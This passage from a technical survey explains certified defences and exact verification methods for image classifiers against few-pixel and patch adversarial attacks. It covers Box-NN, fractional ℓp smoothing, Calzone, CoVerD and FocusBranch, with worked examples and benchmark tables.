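A defender can choose masks that cover more than one patch shape. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of a photograph's pixels, from long thin strips to squares. For two patches, the defence needs a mask for every pair of positions, and the certificate must check combinations of up to four basic masks. With 36 basic masks, the number of combinations grows from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two.

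The table shows PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on 500 images from each dataset.

| Permitted attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One square of 1% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square of 2% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Splitting the same altered area into two squares lowers certified accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 14.6 on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence they tested could certify any image against two larger patches of 48 × 48 pixels each, which together cover about 9% of the image.

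## Classifiers built on distances that count altered features

The voting methods limit a feature's influence by leaving it out of the input to most of the voting models. A classifier can also limit that influence while using the whole input, as long as altering one feature changes its score for each label by at most one. The number of features in which two inputs differ is one such score.

The simplest such classifier would copy the label of the training example that differs from the input in the fewest features. This is too strict for images, because a pixel of brightness 0.50 would count as different from one of 0.51. Pal, Vidal and Sulam's Box-NN, from *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, therefore compares the input with boxes, which allow each pixel a range of values.

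### The nearest box

Each box has a label and gives every feature i a range from aᵢ to bᵢ. A label can have many boxes. The distance from an input to a box is the number of features outside their ranges, which is also the smallest number that must change to bring the input inside the box. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and there is one box for "cat" and one for "dog".

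| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat box | 0–0.3 | 0–0.3 | 0.6–1 | 0.6–1 |
| Dog box | 0.7–1 | 0.7–1 | 0–0.4 | 0–0.4 |
| Input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All four pixels lie inside the cat box's ranges and outside the dog box's, so the image is at distance 0 from the cat box and 4 from the dog box, and the classifier labels it "cat".

Let d₁ be the distance from the input x to the nearest box, and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. The margin is d₂ − d₁. Pal, Vidal and Sulam proved that the prediction stays the same if an attacker alters fewer than margin/2 features.

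To see why, suppose the attacker alters r features and turns x into x′. We can still reach the original nearest box from x′ by undoing the r changes and then making the d₁ changes that led there from x, so its distance is now at most d₁ + r. A rival box must still be at least d₂ − r away. If it were closer, we could go from x to x′ and on to that box in fewer than d₂ changes, which contradicts the definition of d₂. The original label therefore leads by at least

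(d₂ − r) − (d₁ + r) = margin − 2r,

which is positive when r is less than margin/2.

In the example, the margin is 4, so the certified radius is 1. The table shows the worst case, in which the attacker moves each altered pixel from the cat box's range into the dog box's range.

| Altered pixels | Distance to cat box | Distance to dog box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Cat |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Cat |
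| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Dog |

The certificate can understate the true radius, because altering a feature doesn't always reduce the lead by two. Suppose the cat box allowed any value for pixels 1, 2 and 3. Moving one of these pixels into the dog box's range would keep it within the cat box's range, so only altering pixel 4 could reduce the lead by two. After two alterations "cat" would lead by one, but the formula would still give a radius of 1. An attacker may also need more changes when several cat boxes lie near the input, since all of them must end up farther away than a dog box.

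The same argument works for other distances. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) uses it for a nearest-neighbour classifier with a learned distance. The paper proves that a perturbation changes this distance by at most κ times the perturbation's ℓ2 length, so the prediction holds as long as twice that amount is less than the margin. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) compares inputs with labelled reference points, and reported the best deterministic ℓ2 certificates on MNIST at the time.

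### Learning boxes from a count

Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that improve its score. This is difficult when the distance counts features. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and its range ends at 0.3, moving that end to 0.31 leaves the distance unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement.

During training, Pal, Vidal and Sulam replace the count with how far each pixel lies outside its range. For the pixel at 0.8, this distance is 0.5, and it falls to 0.49 when the range extends to 0.31. Training in effect uses an ℓ1 distance to the box, while the finished classifier uses the exact count.

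Training also needs an objective that changes smoothly. Certified accuracy at a single radius depends only on whether each image passes, so it changes in jumps. Pal, Vidal and Sulam therefore add it up over all radii, which gives the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. They then replace the zeros with negative values so that misclassified images also affect the boxes.

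Most boxes would also receive no updates, because only the nearest box with each label affects the margin. The method therefore averages the distances, giving nearer boxes more weight. For distances of 3 and 5, weights proportional to e⁻³ and e⁻⁵ give an average of 3.24, which is close to the minimum of 3 but depends on both boxes. Pal, Vidal and Sulam describe this step as crucial. They also cap each image's contribution at 50, because a few boxes with very large distances would otherwise dominate training.

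Each box starts as a randomly chosen training image, with a range of 0.1 on either side of each pixel's brightness. These approximations cannot invalidate a certificate, because the proof holds for any set of boxes. Poor training can only lead to wrong labels or small margins.

### Digits and clothing

Pal, Vidal and Sulam tested Box-NN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table compares Box-NN's median certified robustness with that of the voting methods at their best settings.

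| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |
| Partitioning, run-off | 12 | not tested |
| Partitioning, plurality | 9 | not tested |
| Ablation, tight certificate | 10 | not tested |
| Ablation, original certificate | 8 | 16 |

Box-NN does best against larger attacks. It certifies at least half of the digits against 13 altered pixels, whereas ablation with the tight certificate certified 39.4% against 12 pixels in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. Against the smallest attacks, ablation and plurality partitioning can certify more images than Box-NN, because with some settings they label more images correctly.

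Box-NN's one-pixel lead over partitioning with a run-off on MNIST is uncertain. The theorem requires fewer than margin/2 altered pixels, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also includes exactly margin/2. An image with a margin of 26 would count as certified against 13 altered pixels, although the theorem covers only 12 and the thirteenth could produce a tie. Unless ties go to the original label, the reported medians could be one pixel too high, in which case the two methods would be equal.

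The lead on Fashion-MNIST is larger, but the comparison uses only ablation's original certificate. The tight certificate raised ablation's median on MNIST, so it might also narrow the gap between 16 and 22 on Fashion-MNIST.

Box-NN's certificate is deterministic, and computing it only requires comparing the input with each box, without running a neural network. It covers only evasion attacks. The boxes come from the training data, so an attacker who alters a pixel in every training image could move the edges of many boxes. The certificate from feature partitioning covers such attacks.

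### Why photographs are harder

Pal, Vidal and Sulam say their method's main limitation is that axis-aligned boxes are hard to learn, especially on more complicated datasets. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so a pixel can be dark in most pictures of a 1 and bright in most pictures of a 0. A ship in a CIFAR-10 photograph can be any colour and appear almost anywhere. A box that covers many ships must therefore allow nearly every value for nearly every pixel, and will also cover many trucks. Narrow boxes avoid this, but each covers few ships.

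Modern classifiers handle such variation by converting pixels into learned features, such as the presence of a wheel. Boxes around learned features would probably improve accuracy, but the certificate would count altered learned features instead of altered pixels. One pixel can affect all the learned features of an ordinary network, so even a large margin might not protect against a single altered pixel.

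Certificates based on distances generally have this problem. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs, and that multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Box-NN's distances have a constant of 1 when we measure the distance between inputs by counting altered features. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) recounts that early researchers calculated bounds on this constant for ordinary networks, layer by layer, and found them very large. Later work built networks with small constants by design, mainly for dense perturbations.

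### What a robust classifier implies about the data

Pal, Vidal and Sulam designed Box-NN after proving that robustness requires the data to be localised, meaning that most of a class's probability lies in a region of small volume. They treat the set of all possible images as a cube with one dimension per pixel and a total volume of 1, so a region's volume is its share of all possible images.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of at most δ when an attacker can alter r of the d pixels. The theorem states that at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

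C · exp(−r²/d), where C = 1/(1 − V)

and V is the volume of all the images that the classifier gives that class's label.

In the proof, an image is safe if the classifier labels it "cat" and no change to r pixels can alter the label. Every safe image therefore differs in more than r pixels from every image with another label. Michel Talagrand proved in 1995 that if a set has volume v, the images that differ from all its members in at least t pixels have a total volume of at most exp(−t²/d)/v. Applying this to the images with other labels, which have volume 1 − V, gives the formula. Since the average error under attack is at most δ, at least one class has no more than δ of its probability outside its safe region.

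The bound is weak at realistic radii. For d = 784 and r = 10, the exponential factor is 0.88, and for Box-NN's radius of 13 it is 0.81. The safe cat images are a subset of the images labelled "cat", so their volume can't exceed V. The theorem improves on that limit only if exp(−r²/d) is less than V(1 − V), which is never more than 1/4. This requires r to be at least 33 for 784 pixels and at least 264 for 224 × 224 greyscale pixels.

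The theorem is also hard to apply to stored images. Each pixel has only 256 possible brightness levels, so there are finitely many images, which together have zero volume. Such data are localised whether or not a robust classifier exists. Pal, Vidal and Sulam point out that people recognise ImageNet photographs even after a few pixels are altered, and conclude that ImageNet is localised. They add that the values of C, r and δ for human vision are unknown, so we can't tell from this how small the region is.

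The theorem extends an ℓ2 result from *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). The earlier proof assumed that no permitted perturbation could take an image outside the allowed range. A sparse attack can reach the edge of the range by turning one pixel white, so the ℓ0 case needed a different proof.

### Separated classes

Two classes could occupy the same small region, so small volume alone does not make a robust classifier possible. Pal, Vidal and Sulam's converse requires the classes to be far apart. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region, and at most γ of its probability within 2r altered features of any other class's region. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ when an attacker alters up to r features.

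The classifier labels an input "cat" if it is within r changes of the cat region and no other. If an image in the cat region is more than 2r changes from every other region, then after an attack on r features it is still within r changes of the cat region and more than r from the others, so its label is still "cat". Box-NN's certificate uses the same reasoning, with boxes as the regions. The argument works for any distance and doesn't depend on the regions' volume, but it gives no method for finding the regions.

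The result helps to explain why some proofs that robustness is impossible don't apply to natural images. Pal, Vidal and Sulam discuss one by Shafahi and colleagues from 2018. For a class that makes up at most half the data, it shows that a random member is misclassified or vulnerable to r altered pixels with probability at least

1 − 2M · exp(−r²/d),

where M is the highest probability density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, M is 1, and with 784 pixels and r = 100 almost every member is vulnerable.

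But suppose half the images are dark, with every pixel below 0.5, and half are light, with every pixel above 0.5. If each class is spread evenly over its own part of the cube, M is 2⁷⁸⁴ and the formula gives a negative number for every r up to 653, so it rules nothing out in that range. A classifier with one box per class gives every image a margin of 784, which certifies it against 391 altered pixels.

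*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives a similar limit for all possible images of n × n pixels. If an attacker can alter some constant multiple of n pixels, no classifier can protect a given share of the images in a class, unless the class is very large. The paper also constructs a classifier that withstands changes to on the order of n pixels. But almost all possible images look like random noise, so the limit does not establish how robust a classifier can be on photographs.

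### Fractional ℓp certificates

Counting features treats a tiny change to a pixel the same as a complete repaint. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, developed certificates for attacks in which small changes cost less, though not in proportion to their size. If the attacker changes feature i by zᵢ, the total cost is

|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … + |z_d|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

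| Change to one feature | p = 1 | p = 1/2 | p = 1/3 | p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 1 the total is the ℓ1 size. As p approaches 0, every change adds nearly 1, however small it is, so the total approaches the number of altered features. For the sixteen-pixel image at the start of this report, adding 0.03 to every pixel has a smaller ℓ1 size than raising one pixel from 0.1 to 1. At p = 1/2 the order reverses, with totals of 2.77 and 0.95.

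The method gives the base classifier a range for each feature instead of its exact value. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins at random positions and reveals only which bin the value is in. If the bins have width w, a change of z moves the value into a different bin with probability z/w, or with certainty if z is at least w. When w is fixed, this probability grows in proportion to z, which suits ℓ1 attacks.

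Levine and Feizi vary the bin width at random. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide half the time and 1 wide the other half. A change of 0.1 then moves the value into a different bin with probability 0.55, and a change of 1 always does. With the right mixture of widths, a change of size z moves the value into a different bin with probability exactly zᵖ/α, where the defender chooses α. The mixture includes a single bin that covers the whole scale, which hides the feature completely. With α = 18, the feature is hidden this way in 17 out of 18 copies.

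If no feature changes its bin, the base classifier receives the same input and casts the same vote. An attack can therefore affect at most a share of the votes equal to its total cost divided by α. Each affected vote can reduce the lead by two votes, so the prediction is safe if the cost is less than α/2 times the winner's lead in vote share. With α = 18, the largest cost the method can certify is about 9.

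The proof also allows a different cost function for each feature, as long as the cost grows with the size of the change at a rate that never increases. In a table, for example, any change of occupation could have a cost of 1, while larger changes in income have higher costs. Levine and Feizi tested the method only on images.

### Exact votes from a fixed list

The certificates are deterministic because stored images have a limited number of brightness levels, so only finitely many bin positions matter. The proof uses only the probabilities for each feature separately and doesn't require the features' bins to be independent, so the method doesn't have to try every combination of positions, which would be impossible for thousands of features.

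Levine and Feizi make one list of B equally likely bins, and each feature cycles through it from its own fixed starting point. After B copies, each feature has used every entry exactly once, so averaging the B votes gives the exact result. An optimisation program chooses the entries so that the probability of changing bins is at most 0.02 below the desired curve and never above it. The certificate is valid because the probability never exceeds the curve. The experiments used 1,000α copies, or 18,000 for α = 18.

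The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at p = 1/2, using the best model for each radius. The ℓ½ radius is the square of the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes to each feature, and each colour channel of a pixel counts as a separate feature. The comparison method converts certificates from Levine and Feizi's earlier ℓ1 defence into ℓ½ certificates.

| ℓ½ radius | Total cost | Channel values the attacker can change completely | Converted from ℓ1 | Fractional method |
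|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| 40 | 6.32 | 6 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| 60 | 7.75 | 7 | 20.8% | 34.4% |
| 80 | 8.94 | 8 | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The two methods' formulas are almost the same at α = 18, so the gain comes from a more accurate base classifier. With ordinary training, it labels 60.8% of the individual copies correctly, compared with 49.5% for the ℓ1 defence. On ImageNet, a model using the method certified many photographs at an ℓ½ radius close to 80 with an accuracy above 50%.

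These certificates are weak against purely sparse attacks. A colour pixel has three channel values, so the 56.7% in the first row applies to attacks that change one pixel. By comparison, ablation certified 74.6% of the images against one-pixel changes in Jia and colleagues' tests.

The fractional certificate also covers mixed attacks. For example, a radius of 80 covers an attack that completely changes five channel values and changes 62 others by one brightness step each. But even one step, 1/255 of the scale, counts as 0.063 at p = 1/2, so the same radius allows one-step changes to at most 142 of the 3,072 channel values. It therefore doesn't cover a slight change to the whole image.

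### When p reaches zero

At p = 0, every altered feature adds exactly 1 to the distance, so the bins are unnecessary. Each feature is fully visible in a fraction 1/α of the copies and hidden in the rest. If α is a whole number, α copies are enough, with each feature visible in exactly one of them. To count whole pixels, the method shows all three channels of a pixel in the same copy.

Levine and Feizi's method gives the same fixed groups of pixels as feature partition aggregation, which appeared a year later, and in both methods altering r pixels can change at most r votes. But Levine and Feizi train a single network to classify all the groups, which takes less computation. As with randomised ablation, the certificate covers only evasion attacks.

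Levine and Feizi's classifiers had somewhat lower certified accuracies than randomised ablation, especially on ImageNet, but certification was much faster. The slowest ImageNet setting used 100 runs of the network and took 0.13 seconds per photograph on one graphics card, while randomised ablation used 11,000 runs and took 16 seconds on four cards. That is nearly 500 times as much computing time for 110 times as many runs, so Levine and Feizi attribute part of the difference to the software.

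## Exact verification of an ordinary trained network

Voting methods and Box-NN get their certificates from specially built classifiers, whereas exact verification works on a network already trained in the usual way. Given the network, an image and a number r, a verifier tries to prove that changing r pixels can never change the label. If no proof exists, an exact verifier with enough time finds an altered image that the network labels differently. Verification doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same.

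The main obstacle is the number of ways to choose the pixels. The table counts them for a 28 × 28 image.

| Altered pixels r | Sets of r pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 15.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 316 trillion |

A verifier can check one set of five pixels by letting their brightness vary over its full range and holding the other pixels fixed. But at a thousand sets per second, checking all 2.4 trillion sets would take 77 years. Practical verifiers therefore need calculations that check many sets at once.

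### Linear bounds on the lead

The verifiers described earlier compute a separate range for each neuron, layer by layer, so they don't record when neurons depend on the same pixels. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel whose brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always 0, but the two ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the pixels (a weighted sum plus a constant). Subtracting one copy from the other then gives exactly 0.

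Most of a network's calculations are weighted sums. The main exceptions are the activation functions, usually ReLU, which returns its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z lies between −2 and 6, ReLU(z) is at least z and at most 0.75z + 1.5. The verifier replaces each ReLU with two such linear bounds and works back through the network to the pixels. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the winning label's lead over a given rival. If this function stays positive for every permitted input, the rival can't win.

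The lines fit better when the range of z is narrow. If z can't be negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the verifier loses no precision.

### The r largest contributions

The last step is to find the smallest value of the linear function over all permitted inputs. Suppose an image has six pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is at least

5.8 + 4x₁ − 5x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄ + 6x₅ − x₆.

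For the brightness values in the table, this comes to 3.8.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Most harmful change | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | To black | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −5 | To white | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −2 | To white | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | To black | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | None | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1 | To white | 0.5 |

If the attacker may alter two pixels, the worst choice is pixels 1 and 3, which leaves a lead of at least 3.8 − 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.2. This one calculation covers all 15 pairs of pixels. A box would have to give every pixel its full range, so the reductions would add up to 6.0 and the bound would fall to −2.2, which is too low to rule out a successful attack. With three altered pixels, the three largest reductions add up to 4.6 and the bound is −0.8, so this method can't determine whether an attack could succeed either.

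The certificates for votes and scores use the same sum of the r largest limits, but here the limits apply only to the linear function, which may lie far below the network's true lead. For a colour pixel, the verifier adds the reductions from the three channels before picking the largest.

Two groups published this rule in 2020 for greyscale images with values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and to any range of values. *FocusBranch* found that auto_LiRPA, one of the 2020 programs, reported some images as verified despite known successful attacks within the limit. The method is sound, but the program assumed that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the test networks can take rescaled inputs outside that range.

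Linear bounds are usually too loose when the attacker may choose any pixel. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested them on up to 100 images per network with a single altered pixel. For a fully connected MNIST network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the bounds certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier proved robust. For three convolutional MNIST networks, in which each neuron receives input from only a small window, the bounds certified between 36 and 57 of about 94 robust images. They certified no images for a larger MNIST network or for any of the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

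### The convex hull of the sparse attacks

Linear bound propagation normally works with convex sets, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the exact convex hull of the sparse attacks, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

Their description measures how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range in that direction. A pixel with brightness 0.8 has moved halfway if it rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.4. The theorem states that the convex hull consists of all inputs that meet two conditions:

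- Every pixel stays within its permitted range.
- The fractions for all the pixels add up to at most r.

The first condition describes the input box. The second describes a shape like an ℓ1 ball, but stretched by different amounts in different directions because a pixel may be closer to one end of its range than the other. For a colour pixel, the second condition uses the largest of the three channels' fractions.

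One half of the proof follows from convexity. A sparse attack moves at most r pixels, each by a fraction of at most 1, so it meets both conditions. Each condition defines a convex set, so the convex hull of the sparse attacks lies inside the intersection of the two sets.

The other half concerns the corners of the intersection, the points that don't lie midway between two other points of the set. Suppose that at some point of the set, a pixel has moved only part of the way. If the fractions for all the pixels add up to less than r, we can move that pixel slightly in either direction without leaving the set, so the point isn't a corner. If they add up to exactly r, which is a whole number, at least one other pixel must also have moved part of the way. We can then move one of the two a little further and the other a little less, or the reverse, so again the point isn't a corner. At a corner,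 every pixel has therefore moved fully or not at all, and at most r have moved, so every corner is a sparse attack. Since a closed, bounded convex set is the convex hull of its corners, the intersection lies within the convex hull of the sparse attacks.

A linear function over the convex hull of the sparse attacks always reaches its smallest value at a corner, so the sum of the r largest reductions is the exact answer for both the hull and the sparse attacks. Replacing the ReLUs with lines makes the bound less precise, but treating the attacks as a convex set at this step does not.

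### Nearly equal volumes, different bounds

The ℓ1-like shape has almost the same volume as the convex hull, so it might seem that we could drop the first condition and keep only the shape. For r = 2, the shape is about 10% larger than the convex hull with six pixels, and 0.002% larger with twenty. The box is far larger, and with twenty pixels the convex hull fills less than a trillionth of it.

However, the ℓ1-like shape has long, thin spikes. Without the box, one pixel can use the whole allowance and move r times as far as its range permits. In the six-pixel example, pixel 1 could fall from 0.5 to −0.5, which is below the value for black. That would reduce the lead by 2 × 2.0 = 4.0 and bring the bound to −0.2, so the proof for two altered pixels would fail. A linear function takes its extreme values at the tips of the spikes, so they affect the bound even though they have almost no volume.

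Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three bounds on randomly chosen sets of up to 200 pixels, where the attacker could alter only a few pixels in each set. The exact bound proved at least as many sets robust as the box bound did, and often more. With five or six altered pixels, even the box bound did better than the ℓ1-like shape, although the box has a much larger volume.

### Covering designs

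These bounds work much better when the attacker can choose from only part of the image. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen used this in Calzone, which they presented at the software conference SPLASH (2023) as the first exact verifier for sparse attacks. If a network withstands any change to a block of 50 pixels, it also withstands any change to five pixels within that block. A verifier can therefore check a collection of large blocks, called a covering design, in which every set of r pixels lies inside at least one block.

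Here is a small covering design for seven pixels and r = 2, with three pixels in each block:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each of the 21 pairs of pixels appears in exactly one block, so seven checks replace 21.

The reduction is much greater on a real image. A block of 20 pixels contains 15,504 sets of five, so covering all 2.4 trillion sets takes at least 157 million blocks. With 50 pixels per block the minimum is about 1.2 million, and with 100 it is about 32,000. But larger blocks are harder to verify, because more pixels can change at once and the bounds become looser.

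Calzone handles this trade-off as follows.

1. Test randomly chosen blocks of different sizes to estimate how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these estimates to choose the block sizes with the shortest expected total time.
3. Cover the image with blocks and check each one with an ordinary box verifier.
4. If a check fails, cover that block with smaller blocks and check those.
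5. If a block of only r pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver.

The exact solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each uncertain ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. The solver then either proves that the block is safe or finds a successful attack. It is slow on large problems, and when it was given the whole task in the Calzone work, it already failed to scale at r = 3.

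Calzone's random sampling affects only the running time. A bad estimate can lead to an inefficient choice of block sizes, but the verifier still checks a complete covering, so the certificate is deterministic. Calzone typically took a few minutes per image, and a few hours on the hardest cases with up to five altered pixels.

### CoVerD's uneven blocks

Good covering designs for hundreds of pixels are hard to find if all the blocks must have the same size. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes. It starts with a covering design for more points than the image has pixels, assigns each pixel to a point, and deletes the unused points from the blocks.

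Suppose an image has only five pixels. We can take the seven-pixel design above and delete 6 and 7, which leaves

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5}.

Every pair of the remaining pixels still appears in a block, although the blocks now have between one and three pixels.

CoVerD calculates the mean and variance of the block sizes from a formula and uses them to predict which candidate design will be fastest, without building them all. In the paper's main example, with r = 4, the chosen design had 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels, compared with 15.6 billion sets of four pixels. Verification took about 23 minutes. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at r = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at r = 5, and it verified some images at r = 6 within 42 minutes.

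CoVerD still used a box for each block, which allows an attacker to alter every pixel in it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box bound with the sum of the r largest reductions, so that only r pixels in each block can change. Larger blocks then pass the check, so fewer are needed. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, verification was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Each test ran three times on eight graphics cards, with a five-hour limit per image. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

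### Focus sets and levels

In CoVerD, all the altered pixels must lie inside the block. FocusBranch, a verifier published in November 2026, relaxes this requirement. It divides the attacks into groups called nodes, each defined by a focus set of pixels and a level ℓ. A node allows at most r − ℓ altered pixels outside the focus set, so if the attacker alters exactly r pixels, at least ℓ of them must lie inside it.

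Suppose r = 4, the focus set is {1,3,7,8} and the level is 2. The node includes an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two are outside the focus set. It doesn't include an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three are outside. A node at level r is one of CoVerD's blocks. A node with an empty focus set at level 0 includes every attack on r pixels.

The worst case for a linear function is still easy to calculate. The verifier takes as many of the largest reductions inside the focus set as the level requires, then adds the largest remaining reductions anywhere in the image until it has r. In the six-pixel example with r = 3, the bound for all attacks together was −0.8. If the focus set contains only pixel 5 and the level is 1, the three reductions are 0, 2.0 and 1.6, so the lead stays at 0.2 or more. This rules out a successful attack on any of the 10 three-pixel sets that include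 pixel 5, out of 20 sets in total. On a 28 × 28 image with r = 5, a proof like this for one pixel would cover about 15.5 billion sets.

### Two ways to branch

When a node's bound isn't positive, FocusBranch splits the node into smaller ones. If the focus set has more pixels than the level, FocusBranch uses a covering design. For the focus set {1,3,7,8} at level 2, the blocks {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8} together contain every pair, so three new nodes at level 2, one for each block, cover the same attacks.

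If the focus set has exactly as many pixels as the level, FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. In an eight-pixel image, the focus set {1,3} leads to six new nodes at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. The verifier can skip many of these nodes. In the six-pixel example, once it has proved the node for pixel 5 safe, it doesn't need to check any larger focus set that includes pixel 5.

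If the linear function stayed the same throughout, branching could never settle every set in the example, because altering pixels 1, 2 and 3 reduces the function by 4.6, more than the lead of 3.8. But FocusBranch recalculates the range of every neuron for each node. A node with fewer permitted attacks usually has narrower ranges, so the lines fit the ReLUs more closely and the bound on the lead rises.

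FocusBranch first samples nodes at different levels and sizes to estimate the share it can prove safe and the time each takes. It then picks the starting level and block sizes with the shortest predicted total time. As with Calzone, poor estimates can waste time but can't invalidate a proof. If a node's focus set has r pixels at level r and its bound still isn't positive, FocusBranch passes the node to the exact solver. 92.6% of the successful verifications never used the solver.

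Both kinds of branching help. On one fully connected network at r = 5, the complete method verified 61 of 70 images, compared with 56 using only covering designs and 49 using only the addition of pixels one at a time.

### Results for up to six altered pixels

*FocusBranch* reports tests on 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons. Most tests used 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image, on a server with four graphics cards. The candidates for verification were correctly classified images with no known successful attack on at most r pixels. To find such attacks, the team mainly used σ-zero, the gradient attack by Cinà and colleagues.

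The table shows the share of candidates that each verifier proved robust. It leaves out two networks that the team tested only at r = 3. "Improved CoVerD" is Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version.

| Altered pixels | Fully connected, FocusBranch | Fully connected, improved CoVerD | Convolutional, FocusBranch | Convolutional, improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
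| 4 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 42.5% | 85.9% | 61.4% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 19.4% | 58.4% | 21.3% |

At r = 5, FocusBranch's successful proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. The time limit was much shorter than the five hours allowed in earlier tests, and improved CoVerD would probably have verified more images with more time.

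Five of the six fully connected networks were trained to resist sparse attacks, which generally makes verification easier. On the sixth, FocusBranch verified 69.1% of the candidates at r = 5 and 22.0% at r = 6.

Part of FocusBranch's advantage also comes from processing many nodes at once on a graphics card, which improved CoVerD can't do. The team therefore repeated the hardest tests with one graphics card and no parallel processing. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 images, compared with 197 for improved CoVerD, and was 5.5 times as fast on images that both verified. On convolutional networks, it verified 140 images, compared with 155 for improved CoVerD, so its lead on these networks in the main tests comes mostly from parallel processing.

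The difference between the two kinds of network comes from the number of pixels that affect each neuron. In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer may depend on only a few pixels. If a node allows even one altered pixel outside its focus set, that pixel can be the most harmful of those few, so the bound is hardly tighter than if the attacker could alter all of them. FocusBranch therefore almost always starts at level r on convolutional networks, where its method is nearly the same as CoVerD's.

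The two networks missing from the table show how quickly the task becomes harder. On the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine MNIST candidates at r = 3, in an average of 13 minutes. On the only CIFAR-10 network, it verified four of five candidates at r = 3, in about five minutes on average. Those five came from ten photographs, after excluding one that the network misclassified and four with known attacks on at most three pixels.

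### Compared with voting

Exact verification can measure a network's actual robustness, whereas a voting certificate may miss many safe predictions. One of the convolutional MNIST networks classified 94 of 100 digits correctly. At r = 6, FocusBranch proved 55 of these predictions robust, 32 had known attacks, and seven remained undecided. The network's true accuracy on these images under the worst six-pixel attack was thus between 55% and 62%.

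This also shows that ordinary networks can be less robust than voting ensembles. Hammoudeh and Lowd's partitioned ensemble with 25 strided groups certified 66.4% of MNIST digits against eight altered pixels, which is more than this network could achieve against six even if every undecided image were safe. The methods are closer for small attacks. At r = 4, FocusBranch verified 87 of 100 images for the best network, while partitioning certified 88.7% of the MNIST test set.

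An exact verifier may need minutes for a single image, while a partitioned ensemble certifies a prediction in milliseconds, so exact verification is more practical for testing a network before use than for checking every incoming image. Exact verification is also limited to small networks and images. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, roughly a billion times as many as an MNIST digit, and the networks that classify such photographs are usually much larger than the ones tested here.

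The certificate covers evasion but not altered training data, although it rules out some backdoors for a particular image. If a verifier proves that changing up to three pixels cannot alter the image's predicted label, no trigger of up to three pixels can alter it either, even if the attacker poisoned the training data. But the poisoning may already have made that label wrong.

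## The same argument for text, graphs and retrieved documents

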